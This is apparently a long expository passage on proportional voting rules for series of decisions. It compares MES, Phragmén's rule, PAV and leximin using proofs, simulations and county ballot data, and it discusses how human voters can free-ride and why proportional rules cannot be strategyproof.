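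An even simpler rule gives every group its share of all the rounds, provided that $T$ is a multiple of $n$ and everyone always approves something. Voters take turns to decide, $T/n$ rounds each. Phillips and colleagues prove that this rule, called serial dictatorship, satisfies a strong collective guarantee similar to PJR. But it does nothing to encourage compromise. A voter may use her turn to choose an alternative that only she approves, even when everyone approves another alternative on her ballot.

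Having all the ballots in advance doesn't solve the problem if the group keeps using MES. An offline version can decide the rounds in any order, and at each step it makes the cheapest purchase available in any undecided round. In the 16-round example, $b$ costs its supporters 1/10 each in all 16 rounds, so the outcome depends on how the group breaks ties. If the five buy $b$ in the first ten rounds, the outcome is the same as before. If they start with the last ten, the other three can buy $a$ in the first six rounds and approve six decisions each. Offline MES has no rule that favors the better order, and Chandak and colleagues show that it fails PJR too.

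### Scoring whole outcomes with PAV

PAV compares complete sequences of decisions. A voter's first satisfied round adds 1 to the score, her second adds 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on. The rule chooses the sequence with the highest total:

$$\text{PAV-score}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{U_D^i} \right).$$

A voter with no satisfied rounds adds nothing to the score. The idea goes back to Thiele's 1895 election method. For four rounds with groups of 66, 33 and 1 voters, the scores are as follows.

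| Outcome | From the 66 | From the 33 | From the one | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,a,a,b)$ | 121 | 33 | 0 | 154 |
| $(a,a,b,b)$ | 99 | 49.5 | 0 | 148.5 |
| $(a,a,a,a)$ | 137.5 | 0 | 0 | 137.5 |
| $(a,a,b,c)$ | 99 | 33 | 1 | 133 |

PAV chooses $(a,a,a,b)$ over the majority outcome $(a,a,a,a)$ and leximin's $(a,a,b,c)$. Lackner and colleagues say that PAV essentially ignores the single voter, who has no proportional claim to any of the four rounds.

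PAV also handles the 16-round example well. It chooses $a$ in six of the first ten rounds and $b$ in all ten remaining rounds. Voters 4–8 are as satisfied as under MES, while the satisfaction of voters 1–3 rises from two to six.

No outcome is better than PAV's for one voter without being worse for another, because an outcome that helped one voter and hurt none would have a higher PAV score, and PAV would have chosen it. Economists call this property Pareto efficiency, and both MES and Phragmén's rule lack it. In the earlier example with seven voters and seven rounds, both rules produce the same wasteful outcome, while PAV finds the better one.

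### Why the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3

Suppose a camp of $s$ voters has won $x$ rounds. Its last win added $s/x$ to the score. If one more win for another camp would add more than that, moving a round to that camp raises the score. At the optimum, $s/x$ is therefore about the same for every camp, which makes $x$ roughly proportional to $s$. Over 100 rounds, the camps of 66, 33 and 1 voters win 66, 33 and 1 rounds respectively, and each camp's last win adds exactly 1 to the score.

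Other weights lead to other divisions of the same 100 rounds.

| Value of a voter's $k$-th satisfied round | Rounds for the 66 | Rounds for the 33 | Rounds for the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| $1/k$ (PAV) | 66 | 33 | 1 |
| $1/k^2$ | 55 | 39 | 6 |
| $1/(Tn)^{k-1}$ | 34 | 33 | 33 |

Constant weights give round-by-round majority. Lackner and colleagues point out that the weights in the last row fall so fast that they reproduce leximin. Between these extremes, a contrarian's share depends on how quickly the weight on each further satisfied round falls. Chandak and colleagues report that, among rules that add up individual voters' scores, only $1/k$ weights give a proportional rule.

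### Maximising the product of satisfactions

PAV closely resembles an aim that economists call Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining, which is to maximise the product of everyone's satisfactions:

$$U_D^1 \cdot U_D^2 \cdots U_D^n.$$

Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A voter with satisfaction $U$ contributes $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/U$ to the PAV score, which is about $\ln U + 0.58$ when $U$ is large. Over 100 rounds, maximising the product and maximising the PAV score both divide the decisions 66, 33 and one.

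They differ when some voters would get nothing. One voter with no wins makes the whole product zero, whereas under PAV that voter only adds nothing to the score. In the four-round election, the product is positive only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ each win at least once, and it is highest for $(a,a,b,c)$, which is also leximin's outcome. In the election with 90 like-minded voters, ten loners and 11 rounds, the only way to avoid a zero is to give the 90 one round and each loner one round. PAV gives all 11 rounds to the 90, because even their eleventh win adds 90/11 ≈ 8.2 to the score, while a loner's first would add only 1.

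In a short series, Nash welfare can favour contrarians as much as maximin does. When there are fewer rounds than camps that never agree, Nash welfare is zero for every outcome, so it can't help the group choose. PAV has neither problem. Teh classes both Nash welfare and maximin as aims with a built-in aversion to inequality, and so measures how much total satisfaction is lost by guaranteeing fair shares instead.

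### Why PAV satisfies EJR

Suppose again that 30 of 100 voters agree in 40 rounds, so they deserve 12 decisions, but that none of them approves more than 11. In each of the 40 rounds, the group could replace that round's decision with an alternative that all 30 approve, leaving the other decisions unchanged. The proof adds up the effects of these 40 separate changes on the PAV score.

Each of the 30 voters approves at most 11 of the 40 decisions, so at least 29 of the changes would give her one more satisfied round. Since she starts with at most 11 satisfied rounds, each of those changes would increase her contribution to the score by at least 1/12. Summed over all 30 voters and all the changes, the gains are at least 30 × 29/12 = 72.5.

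The other 70 voters may lose. A voter with satisfaction $U$ loses $1/U$ when a change removes a decision she approves, and at most $U$ of the changes can do this. Her total loss is therefore at most 1, however satisfied she is, so the 70 voters together lose at most 70.

The effects of the 40 changes on the score add up to at least 72.5 − 70 = 2.5, so at least one change would raise the score by 2.5/40 = 0.0625 or more. But PAV chose the outcome with the highest score, so no such change can exist. Therefore, at least one of the 30 must approve of the outcome in at least 12 decisions.

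For a group of size $s$ that agrees in $k$ rounds and deserves $\ell$ decisions, the same calculation gives

$$s \cdot \frac{k-\ell+1}{\ell} - (n-s) = \frac{sk}{\ell} + \frac{s}{\ell} - n \ge \frac{n}{k},$$

because $s \ge \ell n/k$. At least one change therefore raises the score by $n/k^2$ or more. The proof works for groups that agree only in some rounds because PAV can change decisions in exactly those rounds. An online or semi-online rule has no way to go back to them.

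### Finding a PAV outcome

With five alternatives in each of 40 rounds, there are about $10^{28}$ possible sequences. Finding the one with the highest PAV score is NP-hard, but optimisation software can often find it for moderately large elections. Chandak and colleagues used such software in their experiments and left out elections with more than 10,000 voters because the calculation took too long.

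A faster method, called local search, settles for an outcome that is good enough:

1. Start with any sequence of decisions.
2. Look for a single decision whose replacement would raise the PAV score by at least $n/T^2$, and make that change.
3. Repeat until no such change is left.

The result always satisfies EJR. If it didn't, the proof above shows that some change would raise the score by at least $n/k^2$, which is at least $n/T^2$, and the search would not have stopped. The number of changes is limited because each one raises the score by at least $n/T^2$, and the score is never higher than $n(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T)$. For 40 rounds, this allows fewer than 6,900 changes, regardless of the number of voters. With five alternatives per round, each step compares at most 160 replacements.

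The four-round election shows that the starting point and the order of changes can affect the result. The threshold for a change is 100/16 = 6.25 points. Starting from $(a,a,a,a)$, the search replaces one $a$ with $b$, gains 16.5 points and stops at the PAV outcome. Starting from leximin's $(a,a,b,c)$, it may replace $c$ with $b$, which gains 15.5 points and leads to $(a,a,b,b)$. One more change would reach the PAV outcome, but it would add only 5.5 points, so the search stops. The 33 voters then get their choice in half the rounds. EJR allows this because it guarantees the 66 only two rounds. A group can avoid this result by continuing until no change raises the score, but the search is then no longer guaranteed to be quick.

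Even that may not lead to the best outcome, because sometimes two decisions have to change at once. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, five voters make two decisions, and each submits the same ballot both times: $\{a,c,d\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. The outcome $(a,b)$ satisfies every voter once. The outcome $(c,d)$ is better because it satisfies the first voter twice and the others once. But changing only one decision in $(a,b)$ never raises the score, so the search can stop there.

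A group with all the ballots could also look for the outcome with the highest total satisfaction among those that satisfy EJR. Suppose a camp of 51 and a camp of 49 make four decisions. EJR guarantees the larger camp two decisions and the smaller camp one. Giving the remaining decision to the larger camp produces the highest total, 202. PAV gives each camp two decisions, which lowers the total only to 200 and is much closer to their exact shares of 2.04 and 1.96. Teh proves that finding the highest total under EJR is also NP-hard, even if voters' ballots never change, but he gives methods that are manageable when there are only a few types of voter.

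### Yes/no decisions

Proportional shares are easier to guarantee when every decision is a yes/no question and every voter has an opinion on it, because at least half of any group's members are then on the same side of each question. Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, use this fact to give guarantees to all groups, including those whose members rarely agree. They consider this important because empirical work on committee elections suggests that groups with very similar preferences are rare.

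They call a rule proportional if every set of voters $V$ has a member whose satisfaction is more than

$$\frac{T}{2} \cdot \frac{|V|}{n} - 1.$$

With 100 voters and 40 questions, any 30 voters must include someone with a satisfaction of at least six. If they always agreed, EJR would guarantee one of them 12. In general, the factor of one half can't be removed. If half the voters say yes to everything and the other half say no, a rule that treats them equally gives every voter $T/2$ decisions, so even the group of all voters has no member with more than that.

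PAV and the offline version of MES both satisfy this condition. PAV also guarantees that the average satisfaction of any 30 of the 100 voters is more than five. If the 30 agree on at least 12 of the 40 questions, their average under PAV is more than eight. EJR requires only that one of them reach a satisfaction of three (12 × 30/100 = 3.6, rounded down).

Early stopping is also much less of a problem, because Skowron and Górecki prove that MES leaves at most one yes/no question undecided. If two were left, the voters would still have enough money for two decisions. Everyone is either for or against each proposal, so one side would have at least half of that money, which is enough to buy one decision.

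In the election with ten proposals, 99 supporters and one dissenter, each decision costs 10. After buying nine decisions, the 99 have 9 left and the dissenter has 1, so neither side can afford the tenth. MES stops there, and Phragmén's rule gives the tenth decision to the 99. PAV also accepts all ten proposals, whereas maximin would reject five. Over 100 proposals, both MES and PAV give the dissenter one decision.

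Chandak and colleagues add that when each round has two alternatives, Phragmén's rule, MES and PAV all satisfy the PJR version of the generous definition, under which a group can claim its share of all $T$ rounds.

These results depend on everyone having an opinion on every question. Suppose 100 voters face 40 questions but care about only 20 of them, and on each of those 20 the same 60 voters say yes and the other 40 say no. Each decision costs 2.5, so the 60 can buy all 20 decisions for 50. The other 40 then get none of the outcomes they want, even though they haven't spent any of their budget.

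Skowron and Górecki solve this with an auction, which they call the Method of Coordinated Auctions with Equal Shares (MeCorA). Every question starts with an arbitrary answer and a price of zero. Opponents of the current answer can reverse it by paying slightly more than its price, and those who paid for the old answer get their money back. At each step, the reversal with the lowest cost per person goes ahead. The auction ends when nobody can afford another reversal. In the example, competition raises each of the 20 prices to about 5, so the 60 decide about 12 questions and the 40 decide about eight. With small enough price steps, MeCorA satisfies EJR for yes/no questions.

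PAV also satisfies EJR when voters abstain, but it can divide the decisions differently from MeCorA. Suppose two camps of equal size face 40 questions. One camp says no to all 40, while the other says yes to the first 20 and abstains on the rest. PAV gives the second camp all 20 disputed questions, so each camp gets its way on 20 questions. MeCorA splits the disputed questions equally, so the first camp gets its way on 30 questions and the second on 10.

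The choice between MeCorA and PAV depends on whether winning an undisputed question should count against a camp. If the first camp is deciding matters that affect only itself, MeCorA seems fairer, because those decisions don't make the second camp worse off. If the group wants everyone to be about equally satisfied with the whole programme, PAV is better. EJR can't be used to choose between them because it guarantees the second camp only ten decisions.

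### Which rule fits which situation

When voters know the number of rounds but not the future ballots, no rule can guarantee EJR, and they have to choose between MES and Phragmén's rule. MES is better if the same people are likely to agree throughout and the number of rounds is certain. Phragmén's rule is safer if alliances are likely to shift, because it protects groups that agree only for a while. If all the ballots are known in advance, there is little reason to use either rule, because local search is fast and satisfies all four guarantees.

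| Known in advance | Rule | Guarantees met | Guarantees failed | Fast to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about later rounds | Sequential Phragmén | Weak PJR, PJR | Weak EJR, EJR | Yes |
| Number of rounds | MES | Weak PJR, Weak EJR (and PJR if it makes every decision itself) | PJR, EJR | Yes |
| All ballots | Offline MES | Weak PJR, Weak EJR (and PJR if it makes every decision itself) | PJR, EJR | Yes |
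| All ballots | PAV | Weak PJR, PJR, Weak EJR, EJR | None of the four | No |
| All ballots | PAV by local search | Weak PJR, PJR, Weak EJR, EJR | None of the four | Yes |

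## Choosing a rule on the evidence of simulations and election data

Guarantees such as PJR and EJR only set minimums, so two rules that meet the same guarantee can still satisfy voters to very different degrees. To see how the rules compare in ordinary cases, Chandak and colleagues tested Sequential Phragmén, MES and PAV on simulated voters and on real American ballots. They also tested round-by-round majority, Lackner's Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, and a rule under which voters take turns deciding.

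### Simulated voters

In the simulations, every voter and every alternative is a point in a plane. A voter's position represents her tastes and never changes. Each round has new alternatives, scattered at random over a square. A voter approves the nearest alternative and any others up to 1.5 times as far away, about two in total. Voters who are close together usually agree, but not in every round.

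Chandak and colleagues used four layouts. In the first, one third of the voters cluster around one point and two thirds around another. The table shows the results for 20 voters and 20 alternatives per round, averaged over 1,000 trials of 50 rounds each. It gives satisfaction as a fraction of the 50 rounds.

| Rule | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
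| Round-by-round majority | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| MES, completed by Phragmén | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Taking turns | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Under round-by-round majority, the average voter approves between 24 and 25 of the 50 decisions, but a voter at the 25th percentile typically approves none or one. Under PAV, the average voter approves two or three fewer decisions, while the voter at the 25th percentile approves about 12 more. Phragmén's rule does nearly as well using no information about later rounds. In this layout, using all the ballots in advance gives the average voter only about one more approved decision in 50.

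One of the other layouts has four camps (one with 40% of the voters and three with 20% each), another has a tight minority of 20% against 80%, and a third has two neighbouring camps of 60% and 40%.

| Layout | Average: majority, PAV | 25th percentile: majority, PAV | Gini: majority, PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four camps | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.03, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| 20% against 80% | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.13, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.17 |
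| Neighbouring camps | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.19 |

Among the proportional rules, PAV nearly always has the highest average, followed by Phragmén's rule and then MES, though the gaps are small. Lackner's two rules produce more equal results when the camps are neighbours, with a Gini coefficient of 0.14, but their averages are lower (0.46 and 0.45).

Round-by-round majority does little harm if the camps have enough in common. In a version with 50 voters and longer ballots, the neighbouring camps had an average satisfaction of 0.67 under both majority and PAV. At the 25th percentile, satisfaction was 0.36 under majority and 0.39 under PAV.

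### Choosing what to measure

The lowest satisfaction of any voter was often zero, so Chandak and colleagues didn't report it because it would have shown little difference between the rules. The 25th percentile is more informative, but in a group of 20, four people can lose every vote without affecting it. In the layout with a 20% minority, the minority has exactly four voters, so the 0.13 under round-by-round majority probably describes the less satisfied members of the large camp.

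The Gini coefficient takes every voter into account. It adds up the gaps in satisfaction between all pairs of voters and scales the result by total satisfaction:

$$\text{gini}(D) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} U_D^i} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|U_D^i - U_D^j|}{2n}.$$

The Gini coefficient is half the average gap in satisfaction between two voters, divided by average satisfaction. In the first layout, a coefficient of 0.41 means that the satisfaction of two randomly chosen voters differs on average by about 20 decisions out of 50. Under PAV, the average difference is about nine decisions.

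But equal satisfaction is not proportional representation, so a rule that gives contrarians too much can score well on the Gini coefficient. *Perpetual Voting* used a version of the coefficient that measures inequality in influence instead. If $m$ voters approve a decision, each of them gets $1/m$ of a unit of influence. The next table applies all these measures to the electorate of 66, 33 and one voter over 100 rounds.

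| Rounds won by the 66, the 33 and the one | Average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini of satisfaction | Gini of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 (majority) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 66, 33, 1 (proportional) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 34, 33, 33 (leximin) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

Leximin has the best Gini coefficient for satisfaction, but it has the worst for influence because one voter decides 33 rounds alone. A group that worries about contrarians should look at influence as well as satisfaction.

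Chandak and colleagues didn't test a maximin rule. The closest evidence comes from a simulation in *Perpetual Voting*, with camps of 14 and 6 voters, 20 rounds and 10,000 trials. One of its rules, Perpetual Equality, gives each voter more weight than all more satisfied voters combined. It did poorly on equality of influence and on how often voters reached their quotas, the shares Lackner calculates for voters from how many people agree with them. Perpetual Quota did best overall, which is less surprising because it is designed to meet those quotas.

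### Taking turns and drawing a ballot at random

Two simple rules give every voter an equal say without budgets or loads. One is round robin, also called serial dictatorship. The other is a random-ballot rule, in which the group draws one voter's ballot each round and chooses something that voter approves.

If the camps never overlap, round robin is exactly proportional over a full cycle. With 100 voters and 100 rounds, a camp of 66 gets 66 turns. But in the simulations, round robin had the lowest average satisfaction in every layout. Chandak and colleagues implemented it by choosing the first alternative on the voter's ballot in a fixed order, regardless of what anyone else approved. Run this way, round robin misses opportunities for compromise.

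If three friends take turns picking their own favourite restaurants, each may be satisfied only one week in three, even if they would all enjoy the same pizzeria every week. In the first layout, each of the 20 voters gets only two or three turns in 50 rounds, so her satisfaction depends mostly on what the others choose.

A random ballot has the same problem, and its results also depend on luck. In the electorate of 66, 33 and one, the 33 have a 20% chance of winning none of four rounds ($0.67^4 \approx 0.20$). Over 100 rounds, the lone voter wins one decision on average, but has a 37% chance of winning none and a 26% chance of winning at least two. *Perpetual Voting* also tested a rule of this kind, which draws further ballots to narrow the choice if the first voter approves several alternatives. This rule did clearly worse than most rules that keep track of past decisions, and Lackner advises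 against such lotteries for short series.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, compared voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated single decisions. Voters' average satisfaction was 57% with a random ballot and about 67% with most majority methods, where 0% means a voter got her least preferred option and 100% means she got her favourite. They point out that the fairness of lotteries comes from averaging over many decisions. Flipping a coin to choose which of two newlyweds will run the household would be absurd, but flipping one for each of many everyday decisions would be more reasonable.

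Part of the loss is avoidable. Heitzig and Simmons propose a method that lets voters approve a compromise on condition that enough others do too. It then draws one ballot and chooses the most widely approved option on it. With this method, average satisfaction rose to 61%. A group that takes turns could borrow the last step by asking each person to choose the option on her ballot with the most support. This version of round robin would select the pizzeria, though Chandak and colleagues didn't test it.

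### Ballots from Shasta County and Colorado

Some American counties publish anonymised records showing how each voter voted on everything on the ballot, from federal offices to local yes/no measures. Chandak and colleagues used 41 sets of ballots from Shasta County, California, one for each voting district, averaging 32 issues and 1,682 voters each. They also used 169 sets from 14 counties in Colorado. The official method gives each office to the candidate with the most votes, so it corresponds to round-by-round majority.

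| Rule | Average: Shasta, Colorado | 25th percentile: Shasta, Colorado | Gini: Shasta, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-by-round majority | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| PAV | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.34, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.20 |
| MES, completed by Phragmén | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.21 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.34, 0.30 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.16 |
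| Perpetual Consensus | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Taking turns | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.14, 0.17 |

In Shasta County, the average voter loses less than one decision in 32 under PAV, while a voter at the 25th percentile gains about three. A loss this small is plausible because reversing a close decision barely changes average satisfaction. If 55% of voters want one outcome and 45% want the other, choosing the minority's outcome lowers average satisfaction over 32 issues by about 0.003. Six such reversals would account for the whole difference of 0.02.

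Phragmén's rule produces a lower average than PAV but a more equal result. Its main advantage matters little here, since all the ballots arrive on the same day. Round robin does better than one might expect, given that only 32 of about 1,682 voters get a turn. It works much like a random ballot here, provided the order of the records is unrelated to voters' views.

These results provide little evidence about contrarians. With 1,682 voters and 32 issues, even a group that always agrees needs 53 members to deserve one decision, so no single voter deserves one.

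### Limits of the evidence

The American voters could usually choose only one candidate per office, so the records don't show which others they would have accepted. A voter who liked a minor candidate may have voted for a major one instead to avoid wasting her vote. The same people might have voted differently under a proportional rule with approval ballots.

The model also changes what the voters were deciding. For boards with several seats, Chandak and colleagues treated the election as having one winner and the votes as approvals. A voter who helped to elect one of three board members in reality may therefore count as having lost. Every issue has the same weight, so a seat in Congress counts the same as one on a local board. Each district also decides every issue on its own, including those decided statewide in the real election.

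The study leaves out the largest districts. Chandak and colleagues say understanding how the rules behave in political elections would need much more analysis.

The simulations avoid some of these problems but have others. Voters' tastes never change, so the simulations barely test what happens when an alliance breaks up, which is where MES is weakest. Everyone votes in every round. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* and treated absent voters as approving nothing. Absence generally made the outcomes less fair. Voters went longer without a decision they approved under Perpetual Quota, Perpetual Consensus and Phragmén's rule. Influence became more unequal under the first two and somewhat more equal under Phragmén's rule, though it was usually still less equal there than under the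 other two.

Shah and colleagues also warn that voters who miss rounds can return with extra power. Under Phragmén's rule, absent voters take on no load, so they come back with lower loads than those who kept voting. Under Perpetual Consensus, their weight grows by 1 in every round they miss.

### Advice for choosing a rule

If a group has all the ballots before it decides anything, PAV is the best choice. It satisfies EJR, and in these tests it usually had the highest average satisfaction of the proportional rules. The experiments used exact PAV, so a group that uses local search may get slightly worse results.

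For decisions that come one at a time, Phragmén's rule is the safest choice. Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus sometimes satisfy members more equally, but they don't guarantee groups of voters their shares, and they work less well when members are absent. The group should agree at the start whether a member who misses a round keeps her low load.

The reason to choose MES is its guarantee for groups that always agree. In the simulations, it never beat Phragmén's rule on average satisfaction or on satisfaction at the 25th percentile. On the American ballots, its average satisfaction was slightly higher than that of Phragmén's rule, but its satisfaction at the 25th percentile was lower.

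Taking turns suits a small group that wants to avoid calculations and will meet often enough for everyone to get several turns, especially if each person picks the most widely accepted option on her own ballot. A random ballot is reasonable only for a long series of minor decisions.

Round-by-round majority is enough for a group if the least satisfied quarter of its members already approve of nearly as many decisions as the average member. It is simpler, and a proportional rule would change little. A group with records of its past votes can check this and rerun the old ballots under Phragmén's rule to see which decisions would have been different.

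## Misreported preferences and linked decisions

Rules that compensate voters for past losses use the ballots to determine who has lost. A voter can therefore gain by appearing less satisfied than she is. For example, she can oppose an alternative she wants when it will win anyway, which Lackner and colleagues call free-riding. She still gets that outcome, but the rule counts it as a loss and gives her more weight in other rounds.

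### Opposing a sure winner

In their simplest example, three voters make two decisions. All three approve $a$ in round one. In round two, voter 1 wants $x$, voter 2 wants $y$ and voter 3 wants $z$. With honest ballots, maximin may choose $(a,x)$, which satisfies voter 1 twice and the others once each. If voter 2 claims to want $b$ in round one, then on the ballots $(a,x)$ leaves her with nothing and only $(a,y)$ satisfies everyone at least once. Maximin therefore chooses $(a,y)$, and voter 2 gets the outcome she wants in both rounds.

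This backfires if voters 2 and 3 both claim to want $b$, because the only outcome that then seems to satisfy everyone is $(b,x)$. The group gets $b$, which nobody wanted, and voters 2 and 3 get nothing they like.

In a large group, one voter can gain a lot under maximin by pretending to be contrarian. In the earlier example, 99 voters support ten proposals and one voter supports only six of them. If she votes honestly, leximin rejects two of the four she opposes, so she gets her way on eight proposals. If she leaves her ballot blank on the six she supports, only the other four count towards her apparent satisfaction, and leximin rejects all four. The six still pass because the other 99 voters support them. She then gets her way on all ten proposals, while everyone else gets their way on six instead of eight.

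Phragmén's rule and PAV accept all ten proposals whether or not she is honest. A lone free-rider can gain little under a proportional rule unless she can change the result of a close contest.

### Which rules voters can exploit

Lackner and colleagues studied two families of rules. The first is ordered weighted average (OWA) rules, which maximise a weighted sum of the voters' satisfactions, sorted from lowest to highest. The first weight must be positive, and none may be negative. Round-by-round majority, maximin and leximin, described earlier, are all OWA rules.

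The second family is the Thiele rules, such as PAV, which give a value to each voter's first satisfied round, second satisfied round and so on, with no value higher than the one before. Both families also have sequential versions, which decide one round at a time and choose the outcome that raises the score most.

They prove that voters can gain by free-riding under all these rules except round-by-round majority. For PAV, four voters and two rounds are enough to show this. Everyone approves $a$ in round one. In round two, voters 1 and 2 want $b$ and voters 3 and 4 want $a$, and the group breaks the tie in favour of $a$. If voter 1 claims to oppose $a$ in round one, $a$ still wins, but she appears not to have been satisfied yet. Her support for $b$ in round two is then worth 1 instead of 1/2, so $b$ beats $a$ by 1.5 to 1.

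The same trick works under Phragmén's rule, which the theorem doesn't cover. Voter 1 takes on no load in round one, so $b$ needs a level of only 0.67 in round two, compared with 0.83 for $a$.

### When free-riding backfires

Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding under offline leximin never makes the free-rider worse off. But by their definition, a voter free-rides only if her lie doesn't change the outcome of the round in which she tells it. In the example with ten proposals, suppose the lone voter says no to the six she likes instead of leaving them blank. She now seems to oppose everything, so leximin rejects five of the ten, and the ballots don't show which ones she cares about. If the group picks the five at random, she is satisfied with five outcomes on average, compared with eight if she is honest.

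Blank ballots also matter in *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024), which studies a much weaker requirement that rules out only obvious manipulations. A misreport is obvious if its best possible result is better for the voter than the best possible result of honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of honesty. Every deterministic maximin rule fails even this requirement when voters can submit blank ballots, but maximin with a suitable tie-break meets it if everyone has to approve something in every round. Voters may still be able to gain by lying, but they need to know more about the other ballots.

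Under sequential rules, free-riding can hurt the voter who does it, even when the sure winner still wins. Lackner and colleagues show this with an example of five voters and a rule that maximizes the lowest satisfaction in each round and breaks ties in favor of $a$.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Voter 2 | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
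| Voter 3 | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ |
| Voters 4 and 5 | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| Decision if all are honest | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Decision if voter 1 opposes $a$ in round 2 | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |

By opposing $a$ in round two, voter 1 gains round three but loses rounds four and five. Her satisfaction falls from three to two.

Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections to see how common such losses are. Each election had 20 voters and 20 rounds, with four alternatives per round. Voters and alternatives were random points in a square, and each voter approved the nearest alternative and any others up to 20% farther away. For every voter and every round, they checked whether the voter could free-ride in that round alone and how doing so would change her total satisfaction.

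Among cases where free-riding made a difference, it hurt the voter 3.7% of the time on average under sequential PAV and 17.2% of the time under sequential leximin. The closer a rule was to leximin, the more voters could gain from free-riding, but the more could also lose.

Lackner and colleagues call the risk considerable and think it makes free-riding less tempting. That is plausible for sequential leximin, which had roughly five gains for every loss. Sequential PAV had about 26 gains for every loss, so the risk would deter almost no one. The percentages don't measure how much voters gained or lost, and the simulations didn't include Phragmén's rule or MES.

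A voter usually can't see later ballots, so she has to guess whether free-riding will help. Even if she knew all the ballots, determining whether it would help is NP-complete under sequential PAV. This difficulty gives a small committee little protection, because a computer can try the possible ballots.

### Why proportional rules are not strategyproof

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can become more satisfied by misreporting what she approves. Round-by-round majority is strategyproof, because opposing an alternative can only hurt its chances and has no effect on other rounds. Peters (2021) proves in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that no proportional committee rule is strategyproof if there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats.

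His requirements are deliberately weak. If a group of voters large enough to deserve one seat approves only one candidate, the same for all of them, and nobody else approves her, she must win a seat. No voter may gain by leaving candidates she likes off her ballot. And a candidate nobody approves can't win if there are enough approved candidates to fill the seats.

The main part of the proof uses an election with three voters, three seats and four candidates. The ballots are $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{d\}$. Candidates $c$ and $d$ must win, along with $a$ or $b$; suppose it is $a$. Now let voter 2 approve $a$ as well as $c$. The winners must stay the same, or she could get both $a$ and $c$ by hiding her approval of $a$. Next, let voter 1 approve only $b$. Now $b$ and $d$ must win, and the third winner must be $c$, because if it were $a$, voter 1 would have gained by hiding her approval of $a$.

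Peters keeps changing one ballot at a time until the ballots are $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$. At that point $a$, $b$ and $c$ must win. But if voter 3 leaves $a$ off her ballot, the ballots are the same as at the start, so $a$, $c$ and $d$ win and she gets both candidates she likes. Peters found the argument with a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, but it is short enough to check by hand.

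The theorem is about committees, where each candidate can win only one seat. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, extend it to elections where parties can win several seats. Such an election is equivalent to a series of decisions in which the alternatives and ballots never change. They prove that no rule that treats all voters alike is both strategyproof and proportional if there are at least three rounds and four alternatives, and the number of voters is a multiple of twice the number of rounds. Their definition of proportionality is weaker than Weak PJR.

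Borodin and Lueger wrote in March 2026 that nobody had proved a general result of this kind for temporal voting. But a rule for changing ballots must also work when the ballots stay the same, so the result of Delemazure and colleagues already rules out many cases. Their result doesn't cover yes/no questions or other numbers of voters.

They also point out an exception. If the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of voters, each voter can decide an equal number of rounds, and nobody gains by lying. This method, round robin, had the lowest average satisfaction in the simulations by Chandak and colleagues. The improved version, in which the group chooses the most popular alternative that one voter approves, is also strategyproof. The voter whose turn it is always gets something she approves, and the others can help their favourites only by supporting them honestly.

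Another option is to require only that voters who would otherwise get nothing can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Delemazure and colleagues show that only one Thiele rule meets this requirement while giving every large enough single-minded group at least one seat. That rule counts only the first round in which a voter is satisfied, so it doesn't give larger groups larger shares.

### Detecting and discouraging free-riding

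A likely free-rider often opposes alternatives that nearly everyone else supports, or leaves her ballot blank in those rounds. The group can add her missing approvals to the old ballots and run the rule again. If later decisions change in ways that make her worse off, she had something to gain from misreporting. This doesn't prove that she lied, since an honest contrarian can have the same voting record. To help tell the two apart, the group can compare her ballots with what she says in discussion, or see whether she happily uses what she voted against.

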